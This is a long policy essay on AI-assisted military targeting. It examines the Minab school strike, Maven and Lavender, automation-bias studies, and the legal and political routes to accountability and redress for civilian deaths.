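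The staff best placed to ask about civilians never saw the target file. After a drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021, the Biden administration built up teams to prevent civilian harm. They work with commanders on planning, check that targets are military, and help draw up "no strike" lists of places such as schools and religious sites, according to WYSU (2026). About 200 people once did this work across the Pentagon, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the number by roughly 90 percent, and Centcom's team shrank from ten people to one. Centcom later refilled a handful of the positions, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*.

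Investigators told Bloomberg that nobody from the team reviewed the Minab site, partly because of the cuts and partly because of a decision to leave it out of planning. Such reviews had become routine but were never mandatory. The officials could not say whether one would have saved the school. Even ten people couldn't have studied a thousand targets closely, but they could have checked all the coordinates against a map of Iranian schools.

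Human Rights Watch (2026) had credited US forces with improving their procedures in recent years, for example by using several intelligence sources and confirming that a target was a lawful military objective before approving a strike. UN investigators later concluded that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify this target. All of these checks existed in the system, but a commander in a hurry could skip them. If the Pentagon made just one mandatory, a good choice would be to compare old and new images of every target whose record had a warning, because this addresses the mistake that let the school pass review as a target.

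### Competing accounts of AI's part

Soon after the strike, more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether it had used AI, including Maven, to identify the school as a target. Reporters have since received three different answers about the technology's role.

Former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign told Albergotti in March that humans were to blame, because analysts had missed the changes in the images and the public information about the school, or hadn't entered them in the database. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because software can process far more information than analysts can. The Washington Post (2026) also reported that month that the cause was probably an intelligence error on the target list.

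The officials who later spoke to Bloomberg had taken part in the Pentagon's investigation. They agreed that the intelligence was outdated but said overreliance on Maven was also a cause, along with the schedule and the staff cuts. Defense One similarly argues that Maven lets targeting move faster than people can validate its steps.

Palantir denies that its software was at fault. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies." Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for data quality, but said that users often come to understand such tools differently from what the contract says.

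These accounts conflict less than they seem to. People created the false record and failed to correct it, and there is no public evidence that Maven malfunctioned or chose the school independently of that record. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (2026) makes the second point and cites Centcom commander Brad Cooper as saying that humans kept final authority over what to attack and when. But software can contribute to an error without malfunctioning if its users think it performs a check that it doesn't. The investigators' account deserves more weight than the one from March because the investigators had access to much more evidence.

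Palantir may be right about its contract, but the contract wouldn't have helped an officer who had never read it. Somebody at Palantir or Centcom needed to tell users plainly that Maven did not check whether its intelligence was current. The FDA asks for roughly the same disclosure from developers who want their medical software to avoid regulation as a device.

It is harder to say whether the school would have survived without Maven. Staff working more slowly from the same database could have made the same mistake, as the US military has before. But they would probably also have produced a shorter list and had more time to check each target.

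### A thousand targets in one shift

If 20 reviewers split 1,000 targets over a 12-hour shift and work without breaks, they have 14.4 minutes for each target (20 × 12 × 60 ÷ 1,000). Software that finds targets faster increases the number to review, which leaves less time for each. Unless the software also takes over some of the checking, the only ways to restore that time are to add reviewers, lengthen the shift or strike fewer targets.

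| Targets in the shift | Minutes for each |
|---|---|
| 300 | 48 |
| 500 | 28.8 |
| 1,000 | 14.4 |
| 2,000 | 7.2 |

The first two rows match the actual pace three weeks into the war, when the United States was striking 300 to 500 targets a day, according to CSIS figures cited by Al-Monitor (2026). The number of people who reviewed those targets is not public.

In fourteen minutes, a reviewer could open the record, check when it was last updated, compare two satellite images and search for the place online. That might well have been enough for the school in Minab. But fourteen minutes isn't enough to resolve a doubt, which might require waiting for a new image or finding the analyst who wrote a note seven years ago.

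The reviewers would do better to spend more time on doubtful targets. If they spent 5 minutes on each of the 1,000 targets, they would have 9,400 minutes left, enough to spend two hours on each of 78 doubtful ones. If the quick check raised doubts about 150, they would run out of time, and somebody would have to decide what to do with the other 72. Keeping those targets off the list until someone has checked them means the military forgoes some strikes, but leaving them on may get civilians killed. In Minab, by CNN's account, commanders let targets with warnings go ahead.

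### Lavender in Gaza

Reviewers of targets in Gaza reportedly had far less than 14 minutes. In April 2024, +972 Magazine and Local Call, the outlets that had reported on Habsora, described another Israeli system, Lavender, which nominated people instead of buildings. Six Israeli intelligence officers who served in the war told the journalist Yuval Abraham that Lavender used surveillance data to rate nearly everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 by how likely they were to be militants. Early in the war, it flagged as many as 37,000 people as suspected members of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad.

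According to the officers, intelligence staff checked several hundred of these names by hand and found that about 90 percent were correct. The army then approved the use of the lists about two weeks into the war, without requiring officers to examine the raw intelligence behind each name. One officer spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorizing a strike, mainly to check that the person was a man, and described this contribution as a stamp of approval.

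At 20 seconds per name, the 20 reviewers in the example could check all 37,000 names in just over ten hours. If the 10 percent error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of those names were wrong, although the army did not necessarily approve or attack everyone Lavender flagged. The officers said that Lavender sometimes flagged police and civil defense workers, militants' relatives, people who shared a militant's name, and people who had acquired a militant's old phone. Checking the person's sex could catch only a few of these mistakes, because many of these people were men. A reviewer who read the messages that led to the rating might have noticed that a man was an ambulance driver, but nobody required reviewers to read them.

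The 90 percent figure concerned whether a person had links to an armed group. It did not measure how many attacks were lawful or predict who would die in them. The army often bombed these people at home, according to the same report, and a second program, called Where's Daddy?, alerted officers when a target entered the family house. Two of Abraham's sources said that the army allowed the deaths of up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant. Sometimes the target had left before the bomb fell, and officers didn't always check.

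The Israeli military denied much of this. It said it did not use an AI system to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether someone was one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts had to check independently that each target met the requirements of international law and the military's own rules.

The officers described doing without independent checks as approved policy, while the army says it required them, and they can't both be right about that. Both accounts could still be partly true, because officers under pressure can skip checks that their army requires. Records of which files each officer opened, and for how long, would settle much of the disagreement, as similar records would for an insurer's doctors.

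### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

People had trouble reviewing targets identified by machines well before modern AI. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries, which shoot down missiles and aircraft, killed three allied airmen. On March 23, a Patriot's software classified a British Tornado returning to base as a radar-seeking missile. The Tornado's identification signal wasn't working, and the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. They fired, killing both men on board. On April 2, Patriot missiles hit a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had misclassified as a ballistic missile, killing the pilot, Nathan White.

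The crew that shot down the Tornado was still waiting for some of its communications equipment, so it lacked a full picture of nearby aircraft. Other units had information that might have stopped the launch, much as the analyst's note about Minab was in another intelligence tool. In 2005, a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that the Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that crews were trained to trust its software.

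The task force also pointed out that real threats were rare. Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles during a month in which coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions. If the software detected all nine missiles and mistook only one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would raise about four false alarms, and nearly a third of its alarms would be for friendly aircraft. A crew who knew only that the software correctly identified 99.99 percent of friendly flights would trust each alarm far too much.

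### Experiments on advice about force

Researchers can test how readily people follow a machine because, unlike an army, they know the right answers. Colin Holbrook and colleagues (2024) ran two experiments with 558 people in total. To make participants take the task seriously, the researchers first showed them pictures of civilians and of the destruction after a drone strike. Participants then saw a rapid series of aerial images marked as showing enemies or civilians. They saw one of the images again without its mark, decided whether it showed an enemy, and chose whether to fire a missile from a drone. A robot then agreed or disagreed, and participants could change their minds.

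The robot's advice was random. When it disagreed with them, participants reversed their judgment in nearly three in five cases in one experiment and about two in three in the other. Their accuracy fell from roughly 70 percent to 50 percent, no better than chance. The robot's appearance made little difference.

The participants had only glimpsed the images and had no way to know that the advice was worthless, and it's often reasonable to defer to a second opinion when you are unsure. But a reviewer with a thousand targets is often unsure too, and can rarely tell from the output whether the software is performing badly. Because participants committed to an answer first, the researchers could measure how much the robot changed it. As a precaution, a military could measure the same effect by recording its reviewers' judgments before showing them the software's.

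In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), former Pentagon official Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested a larger group, asking 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile with advice from either a human analyst or an AI system. People who knew the least about AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and the bias leveled off among those who knew the most. How often people changed their answers also depended on the difficulty of the task and on their confidence in themselves and in the system.

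Neither study tested officers working in an operations center, who have more training and bear more responsibility. Training may help, but Horowitz and Kahn's results suggest that a short introductory course could leave officers more trusting than no course would. Even 20 hours of training didn't keep the physicians in the 2025 Pakistani trial from being misled by bad advice.

### Errors that software can catch

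People missed the school in Minab for years. Software could plausibly have caught it by comparing images of the same place, checking the age of the record, and searching for a school at the address, which computers can do thousands of times without tiring. After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that recheck the intelligence behind a target for inconsistencies and for facts that would rule the target out. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that these functions had already caught some anomalies that human review might have missed.

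This is encouraging, but we can't tell from one anonymous remark how many anomalies there were, how many wrong targets the new functions missed, or how many alarms were false. The Pentagon could find out by running the functions on old targets that it has since identified correctly, including the school. It would also need to tell reviewers what the functions can't detect. Otherwise, reviewers may again assume that a target is valid because Maven hasn't flagged it.

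Mistakes are more dangerous when software nominates targets than when it vetoes them, because a mistaken nomination that nobody notices may lead to deaths, while a mistaken veto prevents a strike, at least until somebody checks. It therefore makes sense to let software put a target on hold automatically but require a person to release it, much as insurers can let software approve care but not refuse it.

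A 2019 attack in Syria shows why finding more targets isn't enough. During the raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle that American personnel had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, identifies the occupants as three farm workers driving home from an olive press. Two of them died, and the third, Barakat, lost an arm. The US military rejected Barakat's claim. If his account is true, Maven correctly detected a vehicle, but nobody established who was in it.

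Figures from Somalia, where Maven arrived in December 2017, don't show that it protected civilians. According to Banner and Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk* (2026), Airwars documented 64 strikes attributed to US forces in the two years before Maven arrived and 153 in the two years after, while recorded civilian deaths rose from at least 25 to at least 79. Deaths per strike rose from about 0.4 to 0.5. At the earlier rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so most of the increase in deaths accompanied the increase in strikes.

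Not all of this can be blamed on Maven, because the US government had also loosened its targeting rules, designated part of Somalia an area of active hostilities and let lower-ranking officers approve strikes. The number of strikes that used Maven remains classified, and the figures can't show what would have happened without it.

The number of strikes matters even if software makes each one more accurate. If 2 percent of 1,000 strikes hit the wrong target, there are 20 mistakes. If better software halves that rate but lets a military carry out 3,000 strikes, there are 30.

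## Explanation and redress after an attack

Review will not stop every wrong strike, and several groups have a claim to know how one happened. Operators and commanders need an explanation before they act, and may have to give one later. Courts and legislatures need one to supervise the military. Survivors have the strongest moral claim because they have lost the most, but they usually learn less than the other groups.

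### What operators and commanders need to know

The ICRC and the US Department of Defense both want military AI to be explainable. Nathan Wood, the philosopher who criticized vague demands for meaningful human control, thinks explainability will help less than they expect. Wood argues in *Explainable AI in the military domain* (2024) that many autonomous weapons contain no AI, and that most of the others use AI simple enough to explain easily. For the few systems that are opaque, he thinks explanations mainly help the engineers who design and repair them, while soldiers gain more from learning to work well with a system. An explanation could even make soldiers careless if they took it as a sign that the system seldom makes mistakes.

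The experiments with clinicians give Wood some support, since heat maps didn't help them recognize biased models. The argument also works well for a missile that homes in on enemy radar, because its operator mostly needs to know what else nearby might give off a similar signal. It works less well for software that nominates people or buildings. Knowing that Lavender was right about 90 percent of the time doesn't help an analyst check a particular name. The analyst needs the evidence about that man, such as what his messages said and when he acquired his phone. Software can list the records behind a nomination even if nobody can follow how it weighed them. For the school in Minab, reviewers needed only the source and age of the entry that labeled it a navy facility.

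Commanders and their lawyers also need to have and keep that evidence. The legality of an attack depends on what the attacker reasonably expected, so if an attack was based partly on a score, investigators have to know what the commander understood the score to mean. A military could save what each reviewer saw on the screen and which software version produced it. Without those records, investigators could not check a commander's claim, even an honest one, that the target looked well supported.

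### The double black box

Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, says outside supervisors face a "double black box". The inner box is software whose workings people can't follow, and the outer box is the secrecy of the institution that uses it. *Peering into the ‘Double Black Box’ of National Security and AI* (Patel, 2025), a review of Deeks's book on the subject, explains how the two combine. Government lawyers struggle to trace the data behind an algorithm, especially if a contractor trained it. Legislators may not learn why a weapon failed, how autonomous it was or whether it contributed to civilian deaths, so they may not know which incidents to investigate.

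Secrecy can also cause mistakes. In the Miller Center's *Losing public law values*, Deeks points out that fewer people examine a secret policy beforehand, and officials can more easily hide missteps afterward. Deeks's example is the White House's false report that North Vietnam had attacked two American destroyers in the Gulf of Tonkin. If more people in government had known the truth, Congress probably wouldn't have given President Johnson such open-ended authority to use force.

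Deeks wants Congress to pass a law on high-risk national security AI, with reporting duties like those for covert action, and suggests an expert board with access to classified information. Patel supports more reporting but doubts that existing reporting rules suit AI. A covert action is a separate event that officials can report, while software that supports commanders may run day and night, so Congress would have to specify which outputs to report. One workable rule would require the Pentagon to report, whenever a strike killed civilians, which software had handled the target and what it had shown the reviewers.

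That still wouldn't help if the Pentagon refused to report. After Minab, members of Congress knew which incident to investigate and which software to ask about, but they didn't get the answer.

### Why nobody can appeal a strike

If an attacker told the occupants of a real command post about a planned strike and the reasons for it, early enough for them to appeal, they could escape and might learn who had informed on them. They would also have a strong motive to lie in their appeal. No neutral body exists that both sides would trust to hear the case, and there is no time for a hearing once a missile is in flight.

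Bilal Abdul Kareem, an American journalist in Syria, tried something close to an appeal in 2017, when he sued the US government for a chance to show that he was a journalist. He said he had narrowly survived five air strikes in 2016 and believed the government had put him on a kill list because of his contacts with militants he had interviewed. A federal judge ruled in 2018 that he could pursue his due process claim as a US citizen. The government then invoked state secrets, and the judge dismissed the case. In 2021 an appeals court held that he had not plausibly shown that the strikes were American and aimed at him, which would have been very hard to do because any evidence was secret.

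### Substitutes before an attack

Since the people in the building can't object, others have to raise the objections they might have made. Militaries have several ways to arrange this.

The no-strike list is the substitute that civilians can influence most directly, because aid organizations can submit the coordinates of places such as hospitals. It can protect a known building without anyone having to think of that building on the day. The list works only if the crew has it, and it can't protect an ordinary home or a school that the military has recorded as something else.

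Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), a medical charity, had given the US military the coordinates of its hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan. On October 3, 2015, an American gunship took off without the no-strike list in its onboard systems. Its crew mistook the hospital for a Taliban-held building and killed 42 people. About 12 minutes into the attack, MSF reached an American officer by phone. According to the US commander's account, headquarters took another 17 minutes to realize the mistake, and by then the aircraft had stopped firing. The call was an appeal backed by strong evidence, but no one who received it could act in time.

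Additional Protocol I requires armies to make legal advisers available to commanders. These advisers can ask how old an image is, whether a cheaper weapon would spare the neighbors, and whether the expected harm is excessive. They usually have no veto, and they depend on facts from others. A lawyer told that the Minab site was a navy facility could correctly have answered that such facilities are lawful targets. Lawyers also need to be able to give unwelcome advice safely. In February 2025 Defense Secretary Hegseth removed the top lawyers of the Army and the Air Force, and said he didn't want lawyers to be "roadblocks".

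A team can also assign one member to argue against the choice of target. The Air Force's inspector general, Sami Said, recommended this after the Kabul strike of August 2021. The crew had followed a man in a white Toyota for eight hours and taken his ordinary errands as further signs of a bomb plot. A person assigned to argue against the strike might have asked whether the errands also fit an aid worker's day. But colleagues can discount someone who is only playing a role. In a 2001 experiment, Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found that an assigned devil's advocate stimulated original thinking less than a person who really disagreed did. The advocate also works from the same file as everyone else and doesn't know what the target's neighbors know.

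Warnings before an attack can save lives even if the attacker is wrong about the building, but they don't let anyone contest the decision. Mahmoud Shaheen, a dentist in Gaza, told the BBC about a call in October 2023 from a man who said he was from Israeli intelligence and was going to bomb nearby apartment blocks. Shaheen pleaded with him. The caller gave him time to get people out, but told him the order came from people above them both. Warnings also don't help people who can't walk or have nowhere to go. A planner counting on surprise in Iran would have relied on the law's exception for circumstances that do not permit a warning.

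### What courts have done

The best-developed substitute for an appeal comes from Israel. In 2002 two human rights groups, the Public Committee Against Torture in Israel and the Palestinian group LAW, asked Israel's Supreme Court to declare the government's policy of killing suspected militants illegal. In December 2006 the court refused to ban the policy or approve it in general, and set conditions for each attack on a civilian taking part in hostilities:

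- the army must have well-founded information about who the person is and what they have done;
- it must arrest the person instead if it can do so without too much danger;
- the expected harm to other civilians must not be excessive;
- afterward, an independent investigation must examine whether the army identified the right person and how it carried out the attack.

The court added that the state should compensate innocent civilians in appropriate cases. The fourth condition is valuable because it doesn't depend on a survivor having a lawyer and proving who fired. But the court set no deadline for meeting it. A one-ton bomb killed the Hamas commander Salah Shehadeh and more than a dozen civilians in Gaza in 2002, and a government-appointed commission did not report on the attack until 2011. It found that the civilian deaths were disproportionate but that intelligence failures had kept the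 planners from foreseeing them, and it found no crime. The court was also considering individual operations against chosen people. If an army attacked even a tenth of the 37,000 people whom Lavender reportedly flagged, it would need 3,700 such investigations.

American courts have mostly declined to judge strikes. In 2010 Nasser al-Aulaqi sued President Obama after the press reported that the government intended to kill his son Anwar, a US citizen and al-Qaeda propagandist hiding in Yemen. In *Al-Aulaqi v. Obama*, the father asked the court to forbid the killing unless Anwar posed a concrete, specific and imminent threat that only lethal force could stop, and to make the government disclose its criteria for targeting citizens.

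Judge John Bates dismissed the case that December. He held that the father couldn't sue on behalf of an adult son who could have come forward himself, which in effect meant that Anwar had to surrender before he could object. Bates also held that the Constitution left such military decisions to the elected branches, though he found it perplexing that the government would need a judge's approval to wiretap a citizen abroad but not to kill one. An American drone killed Anwar in September 2011, and another killed his 16-year-old son two weeks later. In 2014 a different judge dismissed the family's claim for damages.

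European judges have been more willing to examine strikes after the fact. In September 2009 the Taliban stole two fuel tankers, which got stuck on a riverbed near Kunduz. A German colonel, Georg Klein, called in American planes to bomb the tankers after an informant repeatedly told him only insurgents were there. Dozens of civilians were also there, some collecting fuel, and the dead included two sons of a villager called Abdul Hanan. German prosecutors closed their case against Klein in 2010 because he had believed no civilians were present.

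In *Hanan v. Germany*, the father asked the European Court of Human Rights to find that Germany had not investigated the deaths effectively and had left him no effective way to challenge the prosecutors' decision. He did not ask it to rule on the bombing itself. In February 2021 the court agreed that Germany had a duty to investigate, even though the strike took place in Afghanistan, but held unanimously that its investigation was good enough.

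A later German case concerned a country's duties when it helps with another country's strikes. The United States relays data for its drones through Ramstein Air Base in Germany. In August 2012 a drone strike in Yemen killed a policeman and a cleric who had preached against al-Qaeda. Two relatives from the bin Ali Jaber family asked the German courts to make the German government ensure that any use of Ramstein for such attacks complied with international law.

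The Federal Constitutional Court ruled against them on July 15, 2025. It held that Germany can have a duty to protect people abroad if the case is closely enough connected to German state power and there is a serious danger of systematic violations of international law. It found that the relatives had not shown such a danger, and it gave the government considerable discretion in assessing how the United States distinguishes fighters from civilians. A single mistaken strike, however well documented, would not meet the test, and proving a systematic violation requires the rules and data that the attacker keeps secret, as in Kareem's case.

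The family's suit also failed in the United States, where an appeals court dismissed it in 2017 as a political question. Judge Janice Rogers Brown agreed that precedent required the dismissal, but wrote separately that congressional oversight was "a joke". If courts leave these decisions to the political branches, survivors depend on legislators who may lack the information or the will to act.

### Money without an admission

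Militaries sometimes pay survivors without accepting legal responsibility. Germany paid $5,000 for each of about 90 people who died at the tankers, and its courts rejected a separate claim for damages. After the attack on the MSF hospital, the US military paid $6,000 for each death. In 2019 Congress authorized the Pentagon to spend up to $3 million a year on such payments, but the Pentagon made none in 2020.

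At the hospital rate, payments for the 168 deaths that Iranian state media reported in Minab would total about $1 million, less than the price of one Tomahawk missile, so the US government could afford them. But the 2019 law, as enacted, required a local commander to judge that each recipient was friendly to the United States, which would be difficult for a family in Iran. The government would also have to admit, at least implicitly, that its missiles hit the school.

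Payment without an explanation can also seem insulting. According to Reprieve, a group that represented the bin Ali Jabers, a Yemeni security official gave the family a plastic bag containing $100,000 in 2014. Faisal bin Ali Jaber later offered to drop the lawsuit against the US government in exchange for an apology and an explanation, but the government did not settle.

### The admission after Kabul

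On August 29, 2021, as American troops were leaving Afghanistan, a U.S. drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, including seven children. The target, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organization. The military had mistaken him for an Islamic State bomber, and its top general, Mark Milley, initially called the strike "righteous". The New York Times then traced Ahmadi's movements that day and found that he had probably been loading water containers into his car. On September 17, the head of U.S. Central Command, Kenneth McKenzie, called the strike a mistake and apologized.

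Said's review found errors and confirmation bias but no violation of the law, and the Pentagon disciplined no one. It offered the family condolence payments and help moving to the United States. The Times later had to sue to obtain the investigation, which the Pentagon released with redactions. Even so, Ahmadi's relatives got a public statement that he was not a terrorist, and the Pentagon changed some procedures because of what it had learned.

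| American strike | Deaths | Admission of error | Investigation | Discipline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSF hospital, Kunduz, 2015 | 42 | Within days | Redacted report after about seven months | 16 people, none prosecuted |
| Kabul, 2021 | 10 | After 19 days | Summary after two months, redacted report after a lawsuit | None |
| Minab, 2026 | More than 150 | None by early December | Unpublished in early December | None announced |

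### The unreleased report on Minab

Officials told Bloomberg, in an investigation published by the Los Angeles Times, that some Pentagon personnel knew within hours that the United States had hit the school. On March 10 a White House spokesperson said that the Defense Department would release a full report, according to Amnesty International USA. The Pentagon assigned its own investigation to a general from outside Centcom, whom it has not named. Lawmakers say that the general submitted a first version in April and that Centcom then held on to it, according to the California television station KEYT. Appointing an outside investigator provides little independence if the command that carried out the strike can decide when anyone else reads the findings.

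The official explanations kept changing. In May, Centcom's commander, Brad Cooper, said the investigation was complex because the school was on an active cruise missile base, but nearly finished (Stewart and Zengerle, Reuters, 2026). In late June, President Trump said he hadn't read the report and had seen nothing to make him believe the United States was responsible (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). On July 14, he told Fox News he didn't think anyone would ever be able to say what had happened.

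The day before, 25 senators had written to Hegseth and Cooper. Their letter, which Senator Schiff's office (2026) published, gave the two men a week to provide the complete investigation, an unclassified version for the public, a plan to prevent a repeat, and a briefing. The senators wrote that the department owed an accounting to the victims' families as well as to Congress and the American people. The deadline passed without a public report.

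Outsiders did some of the investigating instead. Airwars, which investigated the Syrian olive-press strike, spent months recording the names and ages of the dead, according to its *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike*. A government can use such a list to identify whom to compensate. The list also makes it harder to dispute that children died, but it can't show what a commander saw on the screen.

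The UN's fact-finding mission on Iran also tried to establish that. Its experts, appointed by the Human Rights Council, asked the US government for information and meetings in June and received no reply, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. On September 17 they reported reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks when it struck the school in Minab and a sports complex in Lamerd. They concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, which rules out a stray missile. The US military denies striking Lamerd.

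The mission judged the failure to verify the target in Minab to be worse than negligence, finding that the US had acted "recklessly", aware of a substantial risk that the building was civilian (The Straits Times, *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*). Whether recklessness is enough for a war crime is disputed, and whether one was committed would also depend on what particular people knew. If commanders bypassed warnings that their intelligence was out of date, as CNN's sources said, that would be evidence that they knew of the risk. An officer who sincerely expected Maven to flag old data might have been careless but not reckless.

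The mission also reported that the United States had relied on intelligence suggesting a senior Iranian commander was at the site. The officials who spoke to Bloomberg described an old label and did not mention a commander. Both accounts could be true, but they point to different failures. If planners believed a commander was inside, somebody should have asked where that information came from, and correcting the database would not have been enough. Publishing the Pentagon's report could settle this.

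A White House spokesperson replied that the Human Rights Council had spent decades "spouting unserious nonsense" and that only Iran had committed war crimes. The State Department said that the United States had withdrawn from the council and gave the findings no credibility. In Gulf News's report, neither statement addressed the evidence about the school. The mission called for full reparations, but its findings are not legally binding. Neither the United States nor Iran belongs to the International Criminal Court. The court could investigate only if Iran accepted its jurisdiction or the UN Security Council referred the case, and the United States could veto a referral.

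In October, Hegseth's advisers told some Pentagon staff that they planned to hold the report until after the midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The investigation was officially still going on. The House version of the annual defense bill would require the Pentagon to give the final report to the House Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completing it, and the Senate version also seeks to compel its release.

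Under the House wording, the 30 days would not start until the Pentagon declared the report finished, though officials say it has been all but complete for months. A fixed date would be harder to evade. The bill would also need to require an unclassified version if families are to read the report, because giving it to a committee doesn't make it public.

The elections on November 3 gave Democrats majorities in both chambers. They take control of the committees on January 3, 2027, and Jack Reed, who signed the July letter, is in line to chair the Senate Armed Services Committee, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). A chair can hold hearings and, with the committee's support, subpoena documents. The defense bill was still unfinished in mid-November, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). By early December, there was no public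 sign of the Minab report.

The Pentagon can explain a deadly failure to families when it chooses to. On March 1 an Iranian drone killed six American soldiers at a command post in Kuwait. In mid-November the Army briefed at least three of their families in person on its investigation, once for about three hours, according to CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike*. Several relatives were frustrated by what they saw as a lack of accountability, but they had been able to question a general. Masoumeh Zakeri's nine-year-old daughter, Motahreh, died at the school in Minab. Six months later Zakeri was still going over their last evening together, according to Arab News' *Iranian parents still gripped by grief, six months after school strike* (2026). By then the US government had not publicly acknowledged that its missiles killed her daughter.

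## Why targeting is treated as the most controversial case

Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade. More than 300 organizations belong to Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns for a treaty on these weapons, according to Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). Using software to deny medical care can also cause deaths, but the response has mostly been lawsuits and state insurance laws. Philosophers, lawyers and campaigners have given several reasons why targeting is worse, though most of these reasons also apply to some medical decisions.

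### Public attitudes

Around the end of 2020, Ipsos surveyed people in 28 countries for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots and found that 62 percent opposed using weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention, while 21 percent supported it. About two-thirds of the opponents said such weapons would cross a moral line because machines should not be allowed to kill. In a December 2022 survey by the Pew Research Center, 60 percent of American adults said they would be uncomfortable if their health care provider relied on AI to diagnose disease and recommend treatments.

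The percentages are close, but the questions were different. Someone can feel uneasy about a doctor's software and still want it to be legal. Both surveys also predate most of today's AI, and neither included questions about coverage denials or software that only recommends targets. But fear of mistakes doesn't fully explain either result. More of Pew's respondents expected AI to reduce medical mistakes (40 percent) than to increase them (27 percent), but 57 percent thought it would harm patients' relationships with their providers.

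Opposition to autonomous weapons also depends on the scenario. In survey experiments that Michael Horowitz published in 2016, Americans supported developing the weapons more when told that other countries or armed groups were doing so. Respondents were also much more willing to use the weapons to protect American troops.

### Four differences from medicine

| | Clinical care | Insurance coverage | Military targeting |
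|---|---|---|---|
| Worst result of an error | Death | Death | Death, often of several people |
| Whom the decision should benefit | The patient | The patient and others who pay into the plan | The attacker's side |
| Who bears the cost of waiting | Usually the patient | Usually the patient | Usually the attacker's side |
| Chance to object in time | The patient can refuse or ask another doctor | Appeal, sometimes too late | Almost none |
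| Outside checks | Regulators, licensing boards, courts | Regulators, outside reviewers, courts | Few, and often secret |

Decisions in both medicine and targeting can cause irreversible harm, which is a reason to review them beforehand. A strike can kill people, an amputation is permanent, and a tumor that an insurer leaves untreated for three months may no longer be curable. The two fields differ in whom a delay can harm. A patient who waits for a second doctor may get worse, so a hospital has to weigh the risk of a wrong treatment against the risk of a late one. A commander who waits for a new satellite image may lose an opportunity to attack, and a spared enemy may later kill soldiers, but the wait doesn't endanger the people in the building, whom the extra check is meant to protect.

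Targets also get no hearing or appeal. Software didn't take these away, because war has always allowed attacks without them. A soldier may lawfully shoot an enemy soldier who is asleep, for example. But this leaves targets entirely dependent on the attacker's own checks. If an analyst skims a target file, the people in the building have no way to get it reviewed again, as a patient can by appealing when an insurer's reviewer skims a file.

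Another difference is that a doctor acts for the patient, while a commander acts against the target. Coverage denials complicate this, because they go against the patient's wishes and save the insurer money. But the insurer doesn't want the patient to get worse, and would be content if therapy at home worked. A commander who strikes an enemy post wants to destroy it, and often to kill the people running it.

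Denying insurance coverage is closer to killing a family who live next door to a target than to killing the target. The family's deaths, like the patient's decline, would be a side effect of the institution's pursuit of another goal. But the insurer has taken the patient's money and promised to pay for necessary care, whereas the attacker owes the family only what the law requires.

Secrecy is the last of these differences. Stop Killer Robots' *Artificial intelligence and automated decisions* (2022) identified forty countries with published policies on civilian AI, many of which warned about bias, opacity or unclear responsibility. It argues that governments should take the same risks seriously in weapons, where civilian oversight is harder to apply. One could object that secrecy also exists outside war and predates automation. Idaho called its Medicaid formula a trade secret, and armies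 classified their target files when people compiled them by hand.

However, a judge soon made Idaho disclose its formula, while Bilal Abdul Kareem never found out in court whether he was on a kill list. Software adds to the secrecy because even its users may not know what data went into it, as Human Rights Watch points out. These are good reasons to distrust an army's assurances about its software. But a government could remove much of the secrecy by publishing its investigations, without changing who or what selects the targets.

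### Dignity

Some opponents would reject autonomous weapons even if the weapons never made a mistake. Human Rights Watch argues, in a report quoted by Common Dreams, that they would violate human dignity regardless of their accuracy. Some governments have made this argument in Geneva, according to the ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2018).

The philosopher Peter Asaro provided much of the groundwork in *On banning autonomous weapon systems* (2012), which separates the empirical question of whether a machine could make acceptable life-and-death decisions from the moral question of whether it should. He starts with the law of war, under which civilians lose their protection from attack while they take a direct part in hostilities. The ICRC's guidelines set three tests for direct participation: the act must be likely to do enough harm, it must cause that harm directly, and its purpose must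 be to support one side against the other. Applying these tests requires someone to interpret a person's intentions and circumstances.

Asaro concludes that the law requires civilians to be correctly distinguished from fighters, and also requires a person to consider the lives at stake before taking them. A commander can delegate the duty to consider those lives only to another responsible agent, such as a subordinate, and a machine isn't one. Asaro argues that killing without this consideration is arbitrary, however accurate the machine is. He compares this to a trial, where a defendant has a right to question whether a rule fits the case and to appeal to human understanding. A program that always reached the same verdicts as a judge would therefore still not provide justice.

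This argument also covers some software that only recommends targets. Asaro thinks human involvement is necessary but not sufficient, because the person also needs time, training and information. Someone who quickly approves targets from a list on a screen "may be no better than an automaton". An officer who spent 20 seconds on a name from Lavender would fail this test. Asaro lists the denial of health care among the automated decisions that might face similar arguments, but doesn't develop the argument for it.

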